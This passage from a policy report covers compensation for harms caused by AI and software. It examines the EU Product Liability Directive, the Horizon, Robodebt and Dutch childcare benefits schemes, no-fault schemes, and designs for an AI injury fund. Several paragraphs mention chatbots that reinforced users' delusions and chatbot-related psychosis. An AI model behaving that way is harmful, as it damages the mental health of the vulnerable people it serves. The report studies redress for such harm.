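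The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and establishes that software is a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. This settles for Europe a question that Conway answered only in part. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. The developer is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, and can't exclude that liability by contract. A defect can also arise from an update or from a system's continued learning after release.

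The harmed person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps her in several ways:

1. **Disclosure.** If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit this to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
2. **Presumption of a defect.** The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
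3. **Presumption of causation.** Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
4. **Complex cases.** If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but they would probably still help a family in Garcia's position considerably, because the company's refusal to release the chats could count towards proving a defect. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so a user could bring a claim if a chatbot had reinforced their delusions and a doctor confirmed the illness.

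Its main weakness is that it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. A rejected mortgage applicant could not claim under it, and someone in Lipps's position could not claim for the months she spent in jail. It also does not normally apply to a deployer, such as a police force, that uses a system without substantially modifying it. The withdrawn directive could have helped with some of those claims, which now depend on each country's ordinary law and on whatever records the harmed person can obtain.

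## Compensation schemes for large groups

When one system harms thousands of people in a similar way, trying their cases one by one would take decades, and most of them would never sue. A compensation scheme applies a single set of rules to all of them. Governments and companies usually set one up after a scandal, or a court approves one as part of a settlement. A few countries run permanent schemes that pay injured people regardless of who was at fault. No compensation scheme seems to exist specifically for AI harms, but three governments have spent years compensating people harmed by official software.

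### What a scheme has to decide

Eligibility rules tend to depend on contracts and records, and some harmed people have neither. Parag Patel managed a post office inside a chain store in South Wales, and says he was held liable for false losses shown by faulty accounting software. The compensation scheme rejected him because he never had a contract with the Post Office, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Relatives and employees can be excluded in the same way.

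A scheme also needs a standard for how much each claimant must prove about the system's error in her case, the loss it caused and the size of that loss. The organisation that ran the system usually kept the records and may have lost them, so some honest claims will fail if the standard is strict. If it is lenient, some people who lost little will be paid.

A scheme can pay each person a fixed sum or assess their loss individually. A fixed sum is quick and spares people from going through the events again, but it takes no account of what each person lost. Individual assessment can match the payment to the loss, but it costs more and can take years.

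Other choices affect whether people can trust the result. The organisation at fault may make the offers itself or have an independent panel make them. The scheme may pay for claimants' lawyers, whose advice is most useful before anyone accepts an offer. It may allow appeals, though few people will appeal if doing so could reduce their offer. The money may come from the organisation at fault, its suppliers or taxpayers.

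### The price of a fixed sum

Suppose 1,000 people claim. Half of them lost 10,000 each, the other half lost 90,000 each, and assessing a case costs 8,000. If the scheme assesses every case and compensates every loss in full, it pays 50 million in compensation and 8 million in administration, or 58 million in total.

Now suppose each person can choose between an immediate payment of 40,000 and an assessment. If everyone chooses the option that pays more, the 500 people with small losses take the 40,000, which costs 20 million. The other 500 go to assessment, which costs 45 million in compensation and 4 million in administration. The total is 69 million, which is 11 million more than assessing everyone, but the scheme settles half the cases immediately and halves the assessors' work.

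A small claim costs 18,000, including both the compensation and the assessment, so paying everyone a fixed sum of 18,000 would have cost the same as assessing them all. Anything above that is extra money spent to settle claims faster.

The scheme would cost 69 million if everyone with a large loss held out for an assessment. But some will be in debt, ill or tired of the dispute, and may take the 40,000 instead. Each person who does so loses 50,000 and saves the scheme 58,000. If 190 of the 500 did this, the scheme would cost no more than assessing everyone, but only because some of the people who lost most had in effect paid for the windfalls of those who lost least.

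A generous fixed sum attracts people who would not otherwise have claimed. If the sum were 40,000, another 300 claimants who had lost 1,000 each would add 12 million to the bill.

### Three failures of government software

Only one of the three failures involved AI in the usual sense, but in all three, officials trusted software over the people it wrongly implicated.

| | Horizon (UK) | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) |
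|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Kept post office accounts | Estimated benefit claimants' income | Chose benefit applications for checks |
| Use of AI | None | None, only fixed arithmetic | A self-learning model, alongside other methods |
| People affected | More than 13,300 paid so far | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | About 69,500 applied, of whom roughly 42,000 qualified |
| Compensation | More than £1.7 billion paid | A$112 million paid and A$475 million approved, besides refunds | More than €1.7 billion paid by the end of 2025, besides later damages |
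| Fixed sum | £75,000, or £600,000 after a wrongful conviction | A$1,000 or A$1,750 | At least €30,000 |
| Expected finish | Some applications open until summer 2027 | July 2028 | Last offers due by the end of 2027 |

### Horizon

Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to the Post Office from about 1999. Software errors sometimes made money appear to be missing from branches. The Post Office insisted that the figures were reliable, demanded the money from the postmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people, and the Post Office held thousands more responsible for losses that never occurred.

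Postmasters complained almost as soon as the system arrived. They formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 of them later sued. A judge accepted their main arguments in 2019, but legal costs and payments to litigation funders (investors who finance a lawsuit for a share of the proceeds) took much of their settlement (Hyde, 2026, *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*). The government opened a further scheme for these claimants in 2023. Other postmasters who had covered false losses could use the Horizon Shortfall Scheme, opened by the Post Office in May 2020, and people with overturned convictions had schemes of their own.

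The Post Office itself made offers to the people it had wronged. It took advice from independent panels and apparently never offered less than they recommended. But the inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, found in July 2025 that it had often been "unnecessarily adversarial" over large claims. People who claimed less than £20,000 usually got what they asked for, but the more someone claimed, the less likely the offer was to match it. Some claimants who rejected a first offer later received one more than £100,000 higher.

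The £75,000 fixed sum, introduced in 2024, had the effects shown in the example. Of the 2,424 shortfall claims settled by the end of July that year, 1,800 had settled for less than £75,000, and those claimants became eligible for a top-up. Williams thought many of them had undervalued their claims and many others received a windfall. The number of claims then more than doubled in about nine months. Williams doubted that thousands of people with losses anywhere near £75,000 would have waited four years to claim. He also feared, without direct evidence, that the cost of paying them would make officials less generous with the largest claims.

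Legal advice would have helped people choose between the fixed sum and assessment, but only 9% of claimants in the inquiry's survey had taken any before preparing their claim. The government paid for advice on this choice in every scheme except the shortfall scheme, which was by far the largest. Williams called this exception "unconscionable and wholly unfair". He recommended that the government pay for everyone's advice, and that people who chose assessment be able to return to the fixed sum for three months after their first offer.

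Running the schemes has been expensive. *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) puts the legal costs of administering the shortfall scheme at £90.6 million. The scheme had paid 11,359 claims by late May, according to *Post Office financial redress data as of 22 May 2026* (2026), so legal costs were about £8,000 per paid claim. That average includes thousands of fixed payments, so assessed claims probably cost more. Another 1,666 claims were still waiting for an offer.

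Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026) reported that the schemes had settled 87% of claims by October 2026. Taxpayers have provided the money because the government owns the Post Office. In June a parliamentary committee was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026).

Postmasters changed the schemes mainly by suing, campaigning and giving evidence. Their lawyers believe the inquiry's hearings pushed the government and the Post Office to improve the schemes. Under a new appeal process, claimants in the shortfall scheme can't receive less than the Post Office's earlier offer. Williams also recommended payments for close relatives who had themselves suffered serious harm, a demand that emerged during the inquiry.

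Sir Wyn Williams had not heard of restorative justice before the inquiry, as he acknowledged in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*. Lawyers for some postmasters proposed a restorative justice programme in their opening submissions. The Post Office had been meeting postmasters individually and helping some with references and news articles, but only those who wanted a meeting got that help. A Fujitsu witness was unsure how the company could carry out some of the proposals. Williams gave the government, the Post Office and Fujitsu until 31 October 2025 to report on a joint programme. The Restorative Justice Council, a British membership body, has since published a report on its Horizon Project, and the Post Office (2025) lists the report among its news. Any restorative justice programme will reach postmasters more than five years after the first compensation scheme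 opened, when many have already been through an adversarial claim.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared it with the income they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost her job appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. Unless she could explain the difference, the government recorded a debt, although it had no legal basis for calculating debts this way.

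The Australian government claimed at least A$1.76 billion through Robodebt and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people, according to Beach's (2026) judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government continued the scheme despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions against it.

A first payout to robodebt victims in 2020 was worth more than A$1.8 billion, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. Much of that was probably cancelled debt, since the government had collected far less. A class action settlement then distributed about A$112 million in 2022 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*, 2026).

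A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later released thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers. In 2024, two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used the documents to seek permission to appeal against the settlement, alleging that senior officials had known the programme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million before the appeal was heard. Harmed people rarely reopen a court-approved settlement, and these two could do so only because the commission had used its powers to make the documents public.

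The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt contributed. In her petition, *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, one bereaved mother had objected to being excluded from the class action. The government had waived her son's debt after he died and then, she wrote, used the waiver as a reason to exclude her. It is unclear whether the petition influenced the negotiators.

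People the government took money from can accept A$1,750 without providing evidence. Those who repaid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had repaid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt claim harmed them. Anyone eligible can ask instead for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and further sums for other losses. The fixed sums are small enough to give people little reason to claim falsely, but they also do little for someone who lost a home or a job and can't face the paperwork for an individual assessment.

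The judge appointed the claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, to run the scheme, with up to A$60 million for its costs. He allowed the litigation funder A$35 million, which left nearly A$440 million for claimants. According to the Federal Court of Australia's notice on the settlement (2025), the split that the applicants and the funder had planned to propose would have left claimants A$403.55 million. Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the funder has appealed.

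About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS, or at most 29% of those with unlawful debts. Any money left over goes back to the government. That would be a poor rule for an AI scheme, because the organisation at fault would gain whenever it failed to reach someone it had harmed.

Claimants can also lose benefits if officials count their compensation as income. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to prevent this. The administrator expects to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the assessed ones by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after Robodebt ended.

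### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back tens of thousands of euros in childcare benefits, often over small mistakes. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff would check, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. AI was only part of the problem, because investigators also pursued all the customers of suspect childcare agencies, and officials applied the law so strictly that a missing signature could cost a family the whole year's benefit.

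In December 2020 the government promised every affected parent at least €30,000. About 60% of those it recognised received exactly that, and the average was about €40,400, according to figures from the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The promise made it very important to identify affected parents correctly. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on a newspaper investigation in which seven people close to the assessments said officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. If they are right, the mistakes cost at least €600 million and delayed help for parents who had suffered real harm. The government is not asking for the money back.

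Parents who lost more can seek further damages, and one way to do so starts from their own account. A foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel, or SGH, describes the procedure:

1. SGH matches the parent with a volunteer called a "listening writer".
2. The two of them write down who the parent was before the affair, what happened, where she is now and where she wants to go.
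3. If the parent wishes, an independent analyst uses the account to work out her damages.

According to a parliamentary document on 1848.nl, the analyst applies standard amounts instead of calculating the actual loss, and the process normally ends in a settlement agreement. So the parent establishes which harms she suffered by telling her story, and the state sets the amount for each. This gives her much more say than a form with fixed boxes would, but less than if she set her own damages.

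According to figures that members of parliament cited in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette, SGH's awards averaged €72,937, compared with about €26,000 from an older damages committee. The members asked the government to explain the gap. It could be that parents with larger losses chose SGH, that SGH compensates harms the committee missed, or that it pays too much for the same harms, but the averages alone aren't enough to tell which.

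Parents can list their losses on a government website and may get an offer within a month. Four in five choose the SGH route instead, although it takes about three times as long, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some may choose it because they expect more money. SGH finishes about 300 cases a month and would need to finish at least 675 to meet the government's deadline of the end of 2027. In September 2026, parents were waiting 180 days just for SGH to start on their claims, according to Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

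Families who want more than the tariff still have to go to court and prove what caused their illness. A court ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully towards one couple from Nijverdal, but it took until September 2026 for an independent examination to link the affair to the psychological harm they and their children had suffered. Their lawyer called this a first in a civil case (Hart van Nederland, *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders*, 2026). In November a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to another victim's children, who had brought the case themselves, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

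### Paying without finding fault

All three governments set up their schemes after people had been harmed. A *no-fault scheme* is set up in advance and pays people for a certain kind of injury whether or not anyone was careless. Some hospitals' early offers, by contrast, depend on a finding of poor care.

New Zealand has had the broadest such scheme since 1974. An injured person sees a doctor or other health provider, who files a claim with the Accident Compensation Corporation, a state insurer. If the corporation accepts the claim, it contributes to the cost of treatment, pays up to 80% of lost earnings, and may add a lump sum for lasting impairment. Levies on employers, workers and vehicles finance most of the scheme, and taxes cover people who don't earn. In return, injured people give up the right to sue for compensation if the scheme covers their injury. They can still seek exemplary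 damages, which punish outrageous conduct.

The scheme is cheap to run. In a 2006 article, Marie Bismark and Ron Paterson put its administrative costs at about 10% of spending, compared with 50% to 60% in malpractice systems elsewhere. But people still have to show that an accident or treatment caused their injury, a requirement that caused difficulty for mesh patients whose claims the insurer at first declined. The scheme also excludes ordinary illness and most mental harm that does not follow from a physical injury, so it would probably not compensate someone whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged.

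The United States runs a narrower scheme for vaccines, which Congress created in 1986 when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Before suing a manufacturer, a claimant must file a petition against the health department in a federal court, where a judicial officer called a special master decides it. If she rejects the result, or waits too long for one, she can still sue in an ordinary court, but a 2011 Supreme Court ruling bars claims that the vaccine's design was defective. A tax of 75 cents on each dose, for each disease it prevents, pays for the awards.

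The Vaccine Injury Table makes it easier to prove that a vaccine caused an injury. It lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which symptoms must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot. If the claimant's injury fits the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For any other injury, the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.

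By mid-2025 the programme had found about 12,000 of 25,000 decided petitions eligible for compensation and had paid roughly $5.4 billion. It also pays the lawyers of people who lose, if the case was reasonable. Cases still often take years, partly because the law allows only eight special masters to hear them. Awards for pain and suffering have been capped at $250,000 since the programme began.

The 1986 law, which parents of injured children had lobbied for, also gives harmed people a part in defining harm. At least two of the nine voting seats on the programme's advisory commission belong to people who represent a child injured by a vaccine. The health department must consult the commission before it changes the table, but the department makes the final decision.

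A second American programme, for emergency measures such as the first Covid-19 vaccines, shows how such schemes can fail. It took away most rights to sue, set a one-year deadline for claims, and did not cover lawyers' fees or provide a court hearing. By mid-2025 it had compensated fewer than 100 of about 14,000 claims.

### Where the money for an AI fund would come from

An AI fund could get its money from settlements or from a levy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (June 2026) proposes that state attorneys general and judges direct money from settlements with technology companies to consumer education, digital literacy, independent research and enforcement. It compares AI harms such as chatbot-related psychosis and deepfake bullying to a public health crisis, and objects that fines now go into general treasuries.

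Spending settlement money on something like a literacy campaign would be prevention, in the terms of Hopkins and colleagues. The money would not go to individuals, so people already harmed would get no reparation. This approach suits harms that no individual can claim for, such as a general decline in children's reading. But the money would arrive only after somebody had won a settlement, and victims with their own claims might reasonably object if the campaign were funded first.

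A levy would bring in money before anyone sued. If a developer with 100 million users paid 50 cents a year for each, the levy would raise $50 million a year. After a tenth went to administration, the fund could make 900 awards of $50,000. The levy might be small compared with the cost of running the product, but if even one user in 10,000 had a valid claim, there would be 10,000 claims for those 900 awards.

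In 2017, the European Parliament suggested a similar scheme for robots. It asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a fund for damage that no insurance covered, and limited liability for manufacturers who contributed to the fund. Limited liability would make such a fund more attractive to companies, but claimants should want to know what they would get in exchange.

### Which harms a fund could cover

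A table of AI injuries would work well when records show what happened. One entry could cover people arrested after a face match and later cleared. Lipps could then claim compensation without first working out which organisation to blame. Other entries could cover sexual deepfakes and benefits wrongly stopped by an automated system.

Mental illness is much harder to compensate. Suppose that heavy users of a chatbot develop psychosis 1.2 times as often as similar people who don't use it. Of every 12 heavy users who fall ill, ten would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which ten. If a fund pays all 12, most of its money goes to people whose illness the chatbot did not cause. If it requires each person to prove that the chatbot more likely than not caused their illness, it pays nobody. The fund could instead pay everyone a sixth of their loss, but the two people the chatbot harmed would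 then receive very little.

Vaccine researchers can compare people who had a dose on a known date with those who did not. A similar comparison for chatbots would require usage records from the companies and medical records from elsewhere, and nobody has yet established a figure like 1.2. Until then, a table could use narrower conditions, such as a psychotic episode during weeks of daily conversations in which the chatbot repeatedly endorsed the delusion. People with less clear evidence would need an individual assessment. Offering a modest fixed sum to those who meet the conditions, and funding legal advice before they accept it, would limit the windfalls and undervalued claims seen in the Horizon schemes.

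### Deterrence and insolvency

A flat levy costs a careful developer as much as a careless one. If the fund also replaced lawsuits, companies would have less reason to prevent harm, and claimants would lose access to the internal documents that lawsuits can uncover. The Robodebt claimants' second settlement shows how valuable those documents can be. An AI fund should therefore defer lawsuits, as the vaccine programme does, instead of abolishing them. Unlike that programme, it should not shield developers from claims over defective designs.

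The fund could also raise a company's levy when its products lead to more successful claims, as New Zealand does for many employers, and recover its payments from companies that broke the law. Neither measure would guarantee good behaviour. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Facebook's share price rose after its $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. Still, a company that pays something for each accepted claim has more reason to fix its product than the Horizon schemes have given Fujitsu.

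The best argument for a levy is that the fund it creates can outlast the company. People with claims against Character.AI must now compete with its other creditors. If the company had paid into a separate fund while it was operating, its creditors could not have claimed that money, and a parent who discovered the harm after the bankruptcy could still apply to the fund. The fund would need enough contributors to survive the failure of a large one. In the American nuclear industry, for example, if damages from an accident at one plant exceed its insurance, all the operators must contribute to a shared pool.

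Those who pay into the fund should not run it. Williams recommended that Britain create a permanent public body to design and run compensation schemes for people wronged by public bodies, because claimants distrust an organisation that decides claims against itself. Such a body could also run an AI fund. It should give harmed people seats on the panel that writes the injury table, and give them written reasons whenever it rejects their advice.
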